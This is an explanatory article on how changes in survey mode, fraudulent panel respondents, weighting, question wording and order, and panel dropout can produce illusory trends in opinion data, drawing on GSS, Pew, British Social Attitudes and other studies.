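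Hout suspected the survey method, and he made that case with Landon Schnabel of Cornell University and Sean Bock of Harvard in the journal *Sociology of Religion* in 2024. They used a second part of the GSS, in which NORC asked people it had interviewed in 2016 and 2018 to take part again, mostly on the web. The earlier interviews gave them information about the people who did not return. According to Religion News Service, they found that biblical literalists made up 36 percent of respondents in 2016 but only 25 percent of the people who completed the follow-up.

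According to the researchers, the gap arose because fewer intensely religious people had agreed to take the survey again. People who did not return were also more distrustful of institutions and had weaker ties to civic life and to the internet. Demographic weights would only partly capture those traits.

A rough calculation shows how much losing religious respondents could change the main survey's results. If everyone who answered in 2021 would also have agreed to a face-to-face interview, then of every 100 people selected, about 17 would answer either way and another 42 would answer only an interviewer. Moving to the web would lose 71 percent of the face-to-face respondents. If those people were, say, 10 percentage points more likely to take the Bible literally than the ones who remained, the measured share would fall by about 7 points without anybody changing their mind.

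Lost respondents could explain the whole 12-point fall in daily prayer only if the gap were larger, at about 17 points, with 61 percent of them praying daily and 44 percent of the rest. A gap that wide is possible, but demographic weights should have removed some of it. The re-interviews can't show how wide it was, because people who skip a second interview may differ from people who ignore a first invitation.

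Religion Watch's *Current Research* describes a talk in which Schnabel used the re-interviews to adjust for people who had dropped out, and found that intense religiosity had not fallen in 2021 and may have risen slightly.

Ryan Burge, a political scientist then at Eastern Illinois University, drew a different conclusion from the same drop. Many Americans regard being religious as a virtue, he told Religion News Service, so they exaggerate their faith to an interviewer and answer more honestly online. On this view, the GSS had undercounted people without a religion for years, and its 2021 figure of about 30 percent brought it into line with other surveys.

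Checks against headcounts and phone records are good evidence that people overstate how often they go to church. Agreement with other surveys is weaker evidence, because many of them are also online and may miss the same people. Pew Research Center's web panel is consistently less religious than its telephone samples, but Pew's 2014 experiment suggests that this is mostly because different people take part, rather than because people answer differently online. Interviewers who visit people at home may still inhibit them more than telephone interviewers do.

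Burge and Hout disagree about whether the old or new figures are closer to the truth, but they disagree little about the trend. If interviewers had been inflating reported religiosity until 2018, the drop in 2021 was still an artefact, caused by a change in measurement rather than in who responded. Neither argument supports the headline that millions of Americans lost their faith during the pandemic.

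NORC's own analysis found less cause for concern. Tanenbaum and colleagues had no data on people who never responded, so they substituted slow respondents. They compared the 2,216 people who completed the survey on the day the invitation arrived with the 200 who took 30 days or more. The reasoning is that a person who needed a month of reminders would not have responded if NORC had stopped earlier.

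The slow group contained more women, more people aged 25 to 44, more Hispanic and non-white people, and fewer graduates. Slow respondents were also less satisfied with their finances and less likely to say they had voted in 2016, but these differences were no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for demographics. They found no significant difference in religious beliefs and habits, even without those controls. They concluded that there was "insufficient evidence of a substantial increase in nonresponse bias". Wells (2024) similarly found that most differences between early and late respondents to the GSS from 2014 to 2018 disappeared after demographic controls.

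This is a weak test of Schnabel and colleagues' claim. With only 200 people in the slow group, a gap of less than about seven points would not usually be statistically significant, even before allowing for the weights. More importantly, everyone in the comparison eventually answered. A devout widow who distrusts institutions and rarely goes online may never respond to a letter, and researchers can learn little about her from a busy 30-year-old who replies after five weeks. Tanenbaum and colleagues stress that they have no information on the 82.6 percent who did not take part. The re-interviews are better evidence because they include earlier answers from people who later dropped out.

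Later GSS surveys also make a collapse look unlikely. *Recent Changes in GSS Questions on Religion* (Schapiro, 2026) gives the unweighted share of respondents with no religion for each survey mode.

| No religion (%) | 2018 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 23.3 | 28.4 | 28.1 | 26.8 |
| Face to face | 22.9 | – | 24.3 | 20.7 |
| Web | – | 29.7 | 32.7 | 32.5 |

Among people interviewed in person, the share reporting no religion was lower in 2024 than before the pandemic. However, respondents could partly choose their mode, so the face-to-face respondents of 2024 are not equivalent to those of 2018. The question also changed. Until 2018, interviewers read out a short list that ended with "no religion". From 2021 they asked only "What is your religious preference?", while web respondents saw a list of options on the screen. Dropping the spoken list may have led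 fewer people to say "none" in person. Schapiro worried mainly about the Protestant share, which fell from 48.9 percent in 2018 to 40.2 percent in 2021, perhaps partly because interviewers no longer read out the word "Protestant".

Austria's general social survey made a similar change, from interviews at home to a web or paper questionnaire. *From Face-to-Face to Push-to-Web*, a study of the change, found that the new method was especially likely to miss people with less education, and that the differences between the modes shrank sharply once the analysis adjusted for who took part.

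### The Quiet Revival

In Britain, by contrast, two surveys appeared to show churchgoing rising. In April 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, which compared surveys that the polling firm YouGov ran in 2018 and 2024. Between the two, the share of adults in England and Wales who said they went to church at least once a month rose from 8 to 12 percent. Among those aged 18 to 24, it rose from 4 to 16 percent.

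YouGov had used an opt-in panel both times, so the mode had not changed, but the people in the sample had. In YouGov's *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study*, the firm acknowledged that the 2024 data contained an unusually large number of fraudulent respondents, enough to move the main result by a few points, because staff had not applied some of its safeguards properly. The safeguards were supposed to exclude people outside the United Kingdom, people who took the survey more than once and people who answered at random, according to The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed ‘Quiet Revival’ report* (2026). The Bible Society withdrew the report on 26 March 2026.

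Panels pay for completed surveys, which attracts people who want the reward and don't care about the questions. Their answers distort the results most when a survey measures something rare. If 4 percent of genuine young adults go to church monthly, and one respondent in eight is bogus and always says yes, the measured rate will be 16 percent. If the bogus respondents say yes only half the time, they would have to make up about a quarter of the sample to produce the same result. Among all adults, bogus respondents who always say yes would need to make up only about 4 percent of the sample to raise a true rate of 8 percent to a measured 12 percent.

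Such rates are plausible in opt-in surveys of young people. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* describes an earlier American test in which 12 percent of young opt-in respondents said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, compared with 1 percent of those aged 65 and over. Young opt-in respondents were also much more likely to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions, whether or not it was true.

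The design of the Bible Society's survey made the problem worse. YouGov had set quotas for combinations of age and ethnicity to get enough young people from minorities. Few genuine panel members belong to these groups, and fraudsters claim to belong to them because they expect more invitations and rewards. A quota meant to make the sample more representative can therefore fill up with people lying about who they are. Weighting adds to the distortion because it gives more weight to anyone who claims to be in an underrepresented group.

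Pew describes work by the political scientist Sean Westwood, who showed that fraudsters can easily use language models to take opt-in surveys under many invented identities and evade the usual checks. John Curtice, a polling expert at the University of Strathclyde, gave a similar warning in Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026). YouGov says that fewer than 1 percent of its British panel members now fail its tests, but that figure can't include fake respondents who pass them. Surveys that invite randomly chosen addresses are less exposed because nobody can sign up for them.

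One such survey, British Social Attitudes, which the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) has run since 1983, showed no revival. Pew's analysis of its data found that the share of adults who were Christians and went to church at least monthly fell from 12 percent in 2018 to 9 percent in 2024, and from 8 to 6 percent among those aged 18 to 34.

These comparisons also have a weakness, because the survey moved from home interviews to an online questionnaire with a telephone option in 2020. The fall between 2018 and 2024 therefore spans both the pandemic and a change of mode, as the drop in American religion did. The next table shows weekly attendance at Christian services among all adults, from NatCen's *No revival in sight* (2026).

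| Year | Mode | 18–34 (%) | 35–54 (%) | 55–69 (%) | 70+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Face to face | 5 | 9 | 8 | 18 |
| 2019 | Face to face | 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 2020 | Online or telephone | 3 | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| 2021 | Online or telephone | 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| 2023 | Online or telephone | 5 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 2025 | Online or telephone | 4 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

The change of mode almost certainly did not hide a revival among young people. The Bible Society's figures implied that churchgoing had more than tripled among those aged 18 to 34. If the true share had risen from 8 to 24 percent, the new method would have had to miss three-quarters of young churchgoers to record 6 percent. There is also no upward trend when the face-to-face years are left out. From 2020 to 2025, when the method stayed the same, between 3 and 5 percent of young adults said they attended weekly.

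The decline is harder to interpret. NatCen concludes that the pandemic has done lasting damage to religious attendance, and reported attendance did drop suddenly in some groups. Among Christians who are neither Anglican nor Catholic, the share attending weekly fell from 21 percent in 2019 to 14 percent in 2020 and then stayed at 13 or 14 percent. A lasting effect of either the pandemic or the new survey mode could produce this pattern. Attendance figures from the large denominations don't depend on surveys, and David Voas, a social scientist at University College London, has pointed out that they too remain below pre-pandemic levels, so at least part of the fall is probably real.

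Among people aged 70 and over, the change of mode explains little of the halving in weekly attendance. The share attending weekly fell from 18 to 13 percent while interviewers were still visiting, stayed at 13 percent when the survey moved online, and then fell to 9 percent. More than half of the total decline happened before the pandemic, so the pandemic is a poor explanation for all of it.

The Bible Society says other evidence still points to a revival. It has commissioned a repeat of the YouGov survey and some surveys that use random samples.

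### Weighting to a remembered vote

Election pollsters have an advantage over people who study religion, because official results show how the country voted. If supporters of one candidate avoid surveys, a pollster can ask respondents how they voted last time and weight the answers to match the result. In 2016, only a quarter of national American polls weighted on past vote or party affiliation, according to Good Authority's *Pollsters are weighting surveys differently in 2024*. By 2024, almost 70 percent did. Keeter and Kennedy (2026) judge that the practice has made polls modestly more accurate in *Weighting Polls on Party Affiliation and Past Vote*.

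Past-vote weighting can also prevent false trends. When one party's supporters become more willing to answer surveys for a few weeks, the party seems to gain support even if no voter has switched. YouGov notes that such shifts in who responds are hard to tell apart from real swings, and weighting to a fixed past-vote target helps to cancel the shifts.

In Morris's test on the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, weighting by party affiliation raised the estimate of Trump's vote share from 43.2 percent to between 48.4 and 50.0 percent, depending on how the weights treated independents who lean towards a party. The method worked less well on the 2020 survey, raising the estimate from 41.9 percent to about 45 percent, well short of the actual 47.7.

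Weighting a poll by past vote matches respondents' recollections to the official result, and those recollections can be wrong. People may forget, claim to have voted when they didn't, or say they backed the winner when they backed somebody else (Nishimura, 2025). If these misreports favour one side, weighting introduces an error into the poll.

In an invented 2026 sample of 1,000 people who voted in 2024, 510 voted for Trump and 490 for Kamala Harris, in exact proportion to the electorate. Thirty of the Trump voters have turned against him and now say they voted for Harris. The pollster sees 480 Trump voters and 520 Harris voters, concludes that Republicans are underrepresented, and gives more weight to the 480. If Republicans will win 90 percent of those 480 in the midterm elections, 20 percent of the 30 who misreported their vote, and 5 percent of the real Harris voters, the true Democratic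 lead is 7.5 points. An unweighted poll would show that lead, but the weighted poll shows 2.5 points.

The error can also go in the opposite direction. If Trump's win leads some Harris voters or nonvoters to wrongly remember voting for him, the pollster will count too many Trump voters, weight them down and exaggerate the Democratic lead.

This choice can affect the results of real polls in 2026. From May to July, Morris's monthly poll put the Democrats an average of 7.1 points ahead in voting for Congress. Its weights included a target for party affiliation that averaged three years of data. Replacing that target with the 2026 figures raised the lead to 7.9 points with past-vote weighting and to 10.0 points without it.

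Morris prefers to keep the past-vote weights because, without them, the sample's recalled vote drifted from a Trump lead of about one point to a Harris lead of two, which does not match the election result. But a representative sample would show the same drift if a few Trump voters no longer admitted to their vote, so the drift is decisive only if people report their past votes correctly. Good Authority reports that some pollsters have found recalled votes to be highly accurate, which would support Morris's reading. A panel can reduce the risk of misreporting by recording each member's vote soon after the election and using that answer from then on.

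Starting to weight a survey by past vote is also a change of method, and it can shift a long series on any attitude that divides the parties. In *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote*, Pew Research Center expects little additional effect on its own panel because it already weighted that panel by party. Pollsters who had weighted only by demographics could see a larger shift.

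## How wording, answer options and question order create apparent change

If a survey organisation rewrites a question, it can report a change of opinion that never happened, even if it keeps the same mode, sample and weights. Researchers measure the effect of a new wording with a split-ballot experiment, in which they give one version to a random half of the respondents and another version to the rest. Any difference in the answers beyond chance must then come from the wording.

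### Welfare, the poor and forbidden speeches

The GSS has run such an experiment since 1984. It asks whether the country spends too little, too much or about the right amount on each of a list of problems. Some respondents hear "welfare", and others hear "assistance to the poor". In *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018*, Smith and Son (2019) give the share of respondents with an opinion who answered "too little".

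| Year | "Welfare" (%) | "Assistance to the poor" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 24 | 63 |
| 1990 | 24 | 69 |
| 1994 | 13 | 59 |
| 1996 | 15 | 55 |
| 2004 | 24 | 70 |
| 2014 | 20 | 64 |
| 2018 | 24 | 73 |

Anyone who compared the answers about welfare in 1984 with the answers about the poor in 2018 would conclude that support for more spending had tripled. Each wording shows much less change when compared only with itself, and both show support falling in the early 1990s and recovering by 2004. But support for spending more on welfare was the same in 2018 as in 1984, while support for spending more on the poor rose by ten points. Keeping the wording fixed doesn't settle which result reflects the trend in American generosity.

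Tom Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, found that the gap between the two versions averaged 43.7 points and never fell below 38. The GSS also varied the wording of ten other items, with smaller effects. "Solving the problems of the big cities" drew 26 points more support than "assistance to big cities", and "improving the condition of blacks" drew seven points more than "assistance to blacks", perhaps because people like to hear that the money will achieve something. Changing "the military, armaments, and defense" to "national defense" made no measurable difference.

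"Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" may not mean the same thing to respondents. According to Smith and Son, people like the idea of helping those on low incomes, but many consider welfare a failed programme. Tom Smith's earlier article *Welfare by Any Other Name* discusses another common explanation, that many Americans associate welfare with minorities. Either way, someone could consistently want more help for the poor and less welfare, so a pollster who swaps one phrase for the other would start measuring a different attitude.

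That explanation doesn't work for "forbid" and "allow", which look like exact opposites. In an experiment Donald Rugg published in 1941, 75 percent of people asked whether the United States should allow speeches against democracy said no, but only 54 percent of those asked whether it should forbid such speeches said yes. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s, as CBS News recounts, and later studies have confirmed the asymmetry. If nobody would both forbid and allow the speeches, about a fifth of Rugg's respondents would have neither forbidden nor allowed them.

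Holleman (1999) asked whether the two verbs call up different attitudes or lead people to report the same attitude differently. The experiments in *The Meanings of 'Yes' and 'No'* support the second explanation. A man who feels mildly uneasy about such speeches may find "forbid" too harsh and "allow" too approving, and so answer no to both questions. His opinion stays the same, but a pollster who switched from "allow" to "forbid" would report that opposition to the speeches had fallen by 21 points.

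### Did Americans become more ideological in 1964?

Wording can also affect how strongly people's answers to different questions are related, and political scientists use those relations to judge whether people think ideologically. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, argued that most Americans did not. He measured what he called constraint, or how well a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinion on another. On domestic issues in 1958, the average correlation was 0.23 among the public and 0.53 among candidates for Congress. A correlation of 0 means that one opinion doesn't help predict another, and 1 means the strongest possible relation.

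A few years later, the public's views on different issues seemed to be as closely correlated as those of politicians. Eric Smith's *The Unchanging American Voter* (1989) reports that the researcher Bennett found average correlations of 0.54 in 1964 and 0.51 in 1968 on a similar set of issues. In 1974, Norman Nie and Kristi Andersen showed that the correlations had jumped between 1960 and 1964 and stayed high until at least 1972. They credited the civil rights struggle, the Vietnam War and the Great Society programmes with making politics matter more to ordinary people.

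The surveys offered little direct support for the story, though it was plausible because Barry Goldwater had run an unusually ideological campaign for president in 1964. Interest in the election was no higher that year than in 1960, and rising education did not explain the jump either.

The election study had also rewritten its issue questions between 1960 and 1964. In 1956, interviewers asked people whether they agreed that the government should make sure everybody who wanted work could find it. In 1964, interviewers said that some people wanted the government to guarantee jobs and a good standard of living, while others thought it should "let each person get ahead on his own", and asked which side the respondent favoured. The new format was meant to counter acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with almost any statement. The next table shows support for federal action under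 the two formats, among people who gave an opinion.

| Federal action | 1956, agree or disagree (%) | 1964, choice of two sides (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee jobs | 63 | 36 |
| Help fund local schools | 74 | 38 |
| Ensure fair treatment of black workers | 70 | 45 |
| Help people get cheap medical care | 61 | 59 |
| Integrate schools | 44 | 48 |

Taken literally, these figures mean that support for federal school funding halved in the same period that Congress passed a school aid law and Lyndon Johnson beat Goldwater in a landslide. Eric Smith finds that unbelievable, and polls that kept their wording showed only small shifts in the early 1960s. He also noticed that the three large falls occurred where the new question gave a real counterargument, such as self-reliance or local control. The new questions on medical care and integration said only that other people wanted the government to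 stay out. In Schuman and Presser's experiments, too, results changed when the question gave a reason to disagree, but not when it only mentioned that some people disagree.

Those shifts concern the level of support. To see how a new format could also raise the correlations, suppose that some of the variation in answers to each question reflects people's attitudes and the rest is noise from guessing, inattention or misunderstanding. The share that reflects attitudes is the question's reliability, and noise weakens the correlation between two questions:

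**observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of question A × reliability of question B)**

If the true correlation is 0.6 and both questions have a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation is 0.24. Better questions, each with a reliability of 0.85, would raise it to 0.51, even though nobody's thinking had become more coherent. The correlations in the 1964 dispute are gammas, which don't follow this formula exactly, but noise weakens them too.

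One-sided questions probably produced more noise because people could agree with a pleasant-sounding goal without noticing that it was controversial. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, could also make people look inconsistent. In 1956, agreement was the liberal answer on jobs but the conservative answer on school integration, because the integration statement said Washington should stay out. Someone who agreed with everything would seem to mix liberal and conservative views. But acquiescence can't be the whole explanation, because it would have made people look more consistent across two questions worded in the liberal direction.

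In 1978, several groups of researchers argued that the question format had produced the apparent rise in constraint. Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus concluded in *Ideological Constraint in the Mass Public* that constraint had probably not increased very much. Bishop and colleagues tested the effect of format with an experiment in *Effects of Question Wording and Format on Political Attitude Consistency*. The most convincing test was to ask the old questions again. Erikson (1978) reports that Sullivan's group put the 1950s questions to people in the Twin Cities of Minnesota in the 1970s, and Bishop's group put them to a national sample. In both cases the correlations averaged about the same as in the 1950s.

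This is strong evidence that most of the jump was an artefact, since a public that had become far more ideological should have answered the old questions more consistently too. A smaller or temporary rise is still possible, because nobody asked voters the old questions in 1964. Among other problems with the comparison, Nie and Andersen's Cold War series joined a 1950s question about keeping soldiers overseas to a 1964 question about talking to communist leaders. Many people favoured both, so the two questions could hardly have measured the same attitude.

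### Inflation and postmaterialism

The wording of the postmaterialism index stayed the same while economic conditions changed. Ronald Inglehart, an American political scientist, proposed in 1971 that people who grow up in peace and prosperity care less about security and more about freedom and participation. Western countries should therefore become more "postmaterialist" as younger generations replace older ones. Much of the evidence came from the Euro-Barometer, a survey of European countries held twice a year, which asks people to pick their two most important goals from a list of four:

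- maintaining order in the nation
- giving people more say in important government decisions
- fighting rising prices
- protecting freedom of speech

People who pick maintaining order and fighting rising prices count as materialists, and those who pick giving people more say in government and protecting free speech count as postmaterialists. People who pick any other pair count as mixed.

Clarke and Dutt (1991), in *Measuring Value Change in Western Industrialized Societies*, argued that the index was very sensitive to the economy because it mentioned inflation but not unemployment. A worker who worries above all about the economy can choose "fighting rising prices" when inflation is high. If unemployment then becomes the bigger threat, the list has no option for it, and a worker who stops choosing prices can't be classified as a materialist, however much they care about material security.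 In the early 1980s, inflation fell sharply in Western Europe and unemployment rose, so the index could have recorded a shift towards postmaterialism even if people were as worried about money as ever.

*The Effect of Economic Priorities on the Measurement of Value Change* (Clarke, Kornberg and colleagues, 1999) tested this argument with split-ballot experiments. Half the respondents got the usual list. For the other half, the researchers replaced the item on rising prices with one on creating jobs (in Canada) or fighting unemployment (in Germany). When they ran the Canadian experiment in 1996, inflation was 1.6 percent and unemployment 9.7 percent. Only 15 percent of Canadians given the usual list chose rising prices as the most important goal, while 52 percent of those given the jobs item chose it.

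| | Materialist, prices list (%) | Materialist, jobs list (%) | Postmaterialist, prices list (%) | Postmaterialist, jobs list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1996 | 25 | 38 | 17 | 11 |
| Western Germany, 1996 | 30 | 42 | 16 | 7 |
| Western Germany, 1997 | 26 | 43 | 17 | 6 |
| Eastern Germany, 1997 | 31 | 52 | 9 | 2 |

In the 1997 German survey, people answered both versions about 15 minutes apart. Among western Germans who saw the usual list first, 69 percent of those it had classed as postmaterialists dropped out of that category when the second list included unemployment. Such a switch can happen without confusion or any change in priorities. Someone who cares most about jobs, then free speech, then having more say will be classed as a postmaterialist on the usual list and as a mixed type on the one that includes unemployment.

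Researchers usually summarise the index by subtracting the percentage of materialists from the percentage of postmaterialists. This balance can also mislead, because it can rise while postmaterialists become rarer. If materialists fall from 20 to 10 percent and postmaterialists from 30 to 25 percent, the balance rises from 10 to 15.

Inglehart and Paul Abramson responded to the economic argument in *Economic security and value change* (1994). After controlling for inflation and unemployment, they reported a significant trend towards postmaterialism in all eight West European countries with enough data. In *Measuring Postmaterialism* (1999), their reply to the experiments, they accepted that short-term conditions, particularly inflation, affect the answers, but defended their claim that generational change caused the long-term trend.

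The two sides had also disagreed about why postmaterialism rose with unemployment in the European data, even though under Inglehart's theory insecurity should make people more materialist. His side found that this relation disappeared once the analysis included a steady upward trend to represent generational replacement. Clarke and colleagues objected that such a trend could equally represent the falling inflation and rising unemployment of those years. The series was too short to distinguish the two explanations statistically.

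Differences between age groups are better evidence for Inglehart, because people of all ages face the same inflation rate when they answer the same survey. When the critics controlled for education, income and the version of the list in their own German data, people aged 18 to 25 had about 15 times the oldest group's odds of being postmaterialist rather than materialist. In Canada, however, they found no significant age difference on this measure.

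A gap between young and old in one survey might also close as the young grow older, so researchers need to follow each generation over time. Inglehart did this in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* and concluded that his predicted shift had taken place. Generational change therefore seems to be part of the trend. The experiments suggest that the index exaggerated the pace of change when inflation fell and unemployment rose, but they can't show by how much because they began only in 1996.

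### Counting people without a religion

Changes in measurement may also have exaggerated the real growth in the number of people with no religion, often called "nones". In Australia's 2011 census, "no religion" was the last option on the list, and 24 percent chose it. The 2016 census put it first, and 33 percent chose it. Hackett and Conrad (2026), in *Changing survey measures and measuring change*, point out that the share rose by only about three points over the same period in the International Social Survey Programme, which kept its question the same. Because readers tend to favour the first option on a list, the new order may account for much of the remaining six points. This estimate is rough because it compares a census with a sample survey. CNN reported that "nones" now outnumbered Catholics in Australia, without mentioning the new order.

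A form can also make one answer less work than another. From 1991, Canadians with a religion had to write its name in a box on their census form, while those without one only had to fill in a bubble. New Zealand and Poland have since made similar changes.

The number of steps in the question matters too. A one-step question, such as "What is your religion, if any?", usually includes "no religion" among the answers. In a two-step question, people first say whether they have a religion, and those who say yes then name it. Somebody baptised as a Catholic who never goes to Mass may pick "Catholic" from a list but say no when asked whether they have a religion. Two-step questions therefore tend to produce more "nones" outside Muslim-majority countries.

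| | Earlier question | No religion (%) | Later question | No religion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia, 2011 and 2021 censuses | One-step | 15 | Two-step | 25 |
| Lithuania, 2001 and 2011 censuses | Two-step | 10 | One-step | 7 |

Slovakia may not have secularised as quickly as it appeared to. The European Social Survey, using a two-step question, had already found 25 percent without a religion in 2012. If that survey and the 2021 census are comparable, the share did not change in nine years. In Sweden, the share with no religion fell by about ten points in a single year when the International Social Survey Programme switched from a two-step question to a one-step question, which is far too fast for a religious revival.

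In *How Measurement Changes Can Exaggerate the Growth of Religious “Nones”*, Conrad and Hackett (2026) say "nones" have undoubtedly become more numerous in many countries this century. They dispute only the size of some reported increases and want more research on how much each change in the question affects the results. A census office could measure this effect by giving a random sample of households the old form in the year it introduces the new one.

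### Question order

Earlier questions in a survey can also change how people answer later ones, which survey researchers call a context effect. Pew Research Center's *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off* gives an example from its 2023–24 religion survey. Pew asked whether people would prefer a bigger government providing more services or a smaller one providing fewer. Americans divide about evenly on this question in Pew's other surveys, but in the religion survey more people preferred a bigger government.

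Pew suspects that the preceding question affected answers about the size of government. That question asked whether the government gives people in need too little help, too much or about the right amount. After thinking about people in need, a respondent may take "services" to mean food and shelter and forget taxes and bureaucracy. Earlier editions of the survey had asked about the size of government in a more neutral place, so Pew decided not to compare the new results with the earlier ones. But it did not randomise the order, so something else about the survey may have contributed.

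In the same survey, fewer people called religion "very important" in their lives than in Pew's other recent surveys. The question came after a long series of others on religion and spirituality. Perhaps people who have just said they seldom pray or read scripture hesitate to call religion very important.

Pollsters can reduce context effects by randomising the order of questions, as they do with answer options. To measure a trend, they also need to keep the order the same from year to year. This is harder than keeping the wording the same, because each new topic added to the questionnaire can affect answers to existing questions, even when their wording hasn't changed.

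### When the same words change meaning

The GSS tries to avoid all these problems by repeating its questions exactly, though its *Changes in Question Wording, Response Categories, and Format* lists exceptions, some of them accidental. Repeating a question exactly can't prevent what it refers to from changing. For example, Pew Research Center has asked about household income in dollar brackets since 2007, and inflation has made an income of $40,000 to $50,000 worth less.

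The same political question can come to measure different opinions. In 1964, 1968 and 1972, the election study asked whether the government in Washington was getting too powerful. At first, conservatives were the most likely to say yes, and people's answers predicted their views on other issues. By 1972, liberals were more likely than conservatives to say yes, and the answers predicted almost nothing about other views. Eric Smith mentions Vietnam and disappointment with the Great Society as possible reasons, and Richard Nixon was also president by then. The overall share saying yes could have stayed the same even as the people saying it changed from critics of social programmes to critics of the war.

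Nie and Andersen dropped the question from their analysis once it stopped separating liberals from conservatives. Their reasoning was sensible, but Eric Smith objects that they applied it to only one question. If researchers remove questions whenever the correlations fall, they are likely to find that ideology remains strong.

Open questions, which let people answer in their own words, have a similar problem. When the election study asked respondents what they liked and disliked about the presidential candidates, 3.3 percent made an explicitly ideological comment in 1960 and 10.6 percent did in 1964. People made about the same number of comments in both years, so Eric Smith thinks they were repeating the language of Goldwater's campaign and had not become more sophisticated.

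His objection is also relevant to a more recent finding. Wattenberg (2019) revived the method of classifying people by how they explain their political likes and dislikes, and found that the share with well-developed belief systems had grown substantially since 2000. Politicians have also become more ideological since then, so some of the growth may come from people repeating politicians' rhetoric, though they could also have learned something from it.

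Some questions contain a claim that stops being true. Since 1973, the GSS has asked about spending on "halting the rising crime rate", and it kept that wording through the 1990s, when crime was falling. Since 1984, a random part of the sample has heard "law enforcement" instead. The original wording drew 12.8 points more support in 1984 but only 4.6 points more in 2004. Tom Smith suggests people may have realised that crime was no longer rising, or "law enforcement" may have taken on more positive associations. He sees no easy way to find out which explanation is right.

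Running two wordings side by side for decades can therefore show that something has changed, but it can't always show what, and it can miss a change that affects both wordings equally. Most of the GSS gaps have been stable, including the one for welfare, but a gap measured in one place or period may not apply in another. In *Lack of replication or generalization?*, Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) found a wording effect that differed between countries and traced the difference to cultural values. If values influence how people react to a word, the word's effect may change as values change.

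### What wording effects imply about opinion

Researchers disagree about whether survey questions uncover existing opinions or prompt people to form new ones. Much of the argument goes back to a panel of voters whom the election study interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Converse found that the same people's answers to the same question were only weakly correlated from one interview to the next. He concluded that many of them had no real opinion and were answering more or less at random.

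Polls may report opinions that some respondents don't have. Suppose 40 percent of people support a policy, 20 percent oppose it, and the other 40 percent have no opinion and pick an answer at random. The poll will show about 60 percent in favour and 40 percent against, although only 40 percent support the policy. A new wording that draws those without an opinion to one side can then produce a large swing even though no one has changed their mind.

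Other political scientists, such as Christopher Achen, blamed the questions. On their account, most people have a fairly stable attitude, and the recorded answer combines that attitude with the effect of the wording and some random error. Random errors largely cancel out in the average of a big sample, but a wording effect does not. On this view, better questions come closer to people's true opinions. If a pollster has to change a question, they can use a split-ballot experiment to measure how much the answers to the two versions differ and adjust the old figures, but the experiment can't show which version is closer to the truth.

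John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued instead in 1992 that people have many considerations about an issue, often conflicting ones, and answer on the basis of whichever come to mind. For example, a woman might have five reasons to want a bigger government and five to want a smaller one. If she thinks of three at random and goes with the majority, she has a 50 percent chance of choosing bigger government. If an earlier question reminds her of two more reasons to want it, the chance rises to 64 percent. Her answers may also vary between interviews because she is ambivalent, even if she knows the subject well and understands the question.

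On this account, a person's opinion is the whole mixture of considerations, and no single wording can capture it. Eric Smith recommends treating poll results as ranges, and cites a 1971 warning that slight changes of wording can shift answers by 15 or 20 percent. A trend therefore shows how answers to one question, asked in one setting, have changed. It may move because a war or an election campaign has brought different considerations to mind, which is a real change in public opinion even if nobody has abandoned a belief.

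The evidence doesn't favour the same account in every case. Stable attitudes can explain why people refuse both to forbid and to allow a speech, and why they look less postmaterialist when jobs are among the answer options. They explain less well the results of Pew's question about the size of government, where the wording and options stayed the same and only the preceding question seems to have mattered. If people have a stable opinion on that subject, at least one of Pew's results must be wrong, but if they construct their answers when asked, both can be right. One result would then describe what Americans say they want just after thinking about people in need, and the other what they say when they haven't been.

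## How panel dropout and repeated interviewing distort trends

Surveys that draw a new sample each time show only the net result of people changing their minds. If support for a policy is 50 percent in two successive surveys, it may be that nobody changed their mind, or that one person in ten became a supporter while another one in ten stopped supporting it. A clear trend can also have more than one cause. In the GSS, support for legal marijuana rose from about 35 percent in 2006 to nearly 60 percent less than ten years later. Some people may have changed their minds, and young supporters may also have replaced older opponents.

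A panel study interviews the same people repeatedly, so researchers can see whose answers changed. This makes panels the best tool for studying change in individuals, but they have two weaknesses that surveys that draw a new sample each round don't. Some members drop out between rounds (panel attrition), and answering the questions can change the later answers of those who remain (panel conditioning).

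### How dropout creates a trend

Suppose a panel starts with 1,000 people, of whom 500 support a policy, and nobody ever changes their mind. Before the second interview, 400 people leave, of whom 160 (40 percent) are supporters. The remaining 600 include 340 supporters, or 56.7 percent. Comparing everyone interviewed in the first round with everyone interviewed in the second would therefore show support rising by 6.7 points.

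The simplest remedy is to count only the 600 people who answered in both rounds. Their support is 56.7 percent each time, so the false rise disappears. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, a study of Dutch values between 2008 and 2020, likewise kept only the 1,599 people who had answered in all seven rounds. The estimated level can still be wrong, though, and the analyst has to assume that people who left would have changed in the same way as those who stayed. That is a strong assumption when the people who stayed were willing to fill in questionnaires for 12 years.

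Weighting can restore the correct 50 percent, depending on why people left. Suppose half the panel is under 40, and 30 percent of the younger half and 70 percent of the older half support the policy. In one case, 60 percent of younger members and 20 percent of older members leave, regardless of their views on the policy. In another, age has no effect on who leaves, but 48 percent of opponents and 32 percent of supporters do. In both cases, the panel loses 400 of its 1,000 members, including 160 supporters.

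| Support (%) | Under 40 | 40 and over | Everyone | After weighting by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full panel | 30 | 70 | 50 | – |
| Those who stay, if age drives dropout | 30 | 70 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| Those who stay, if opinion drives dropout | 35.9 | 75.3 | 56.7 | 55.6 |

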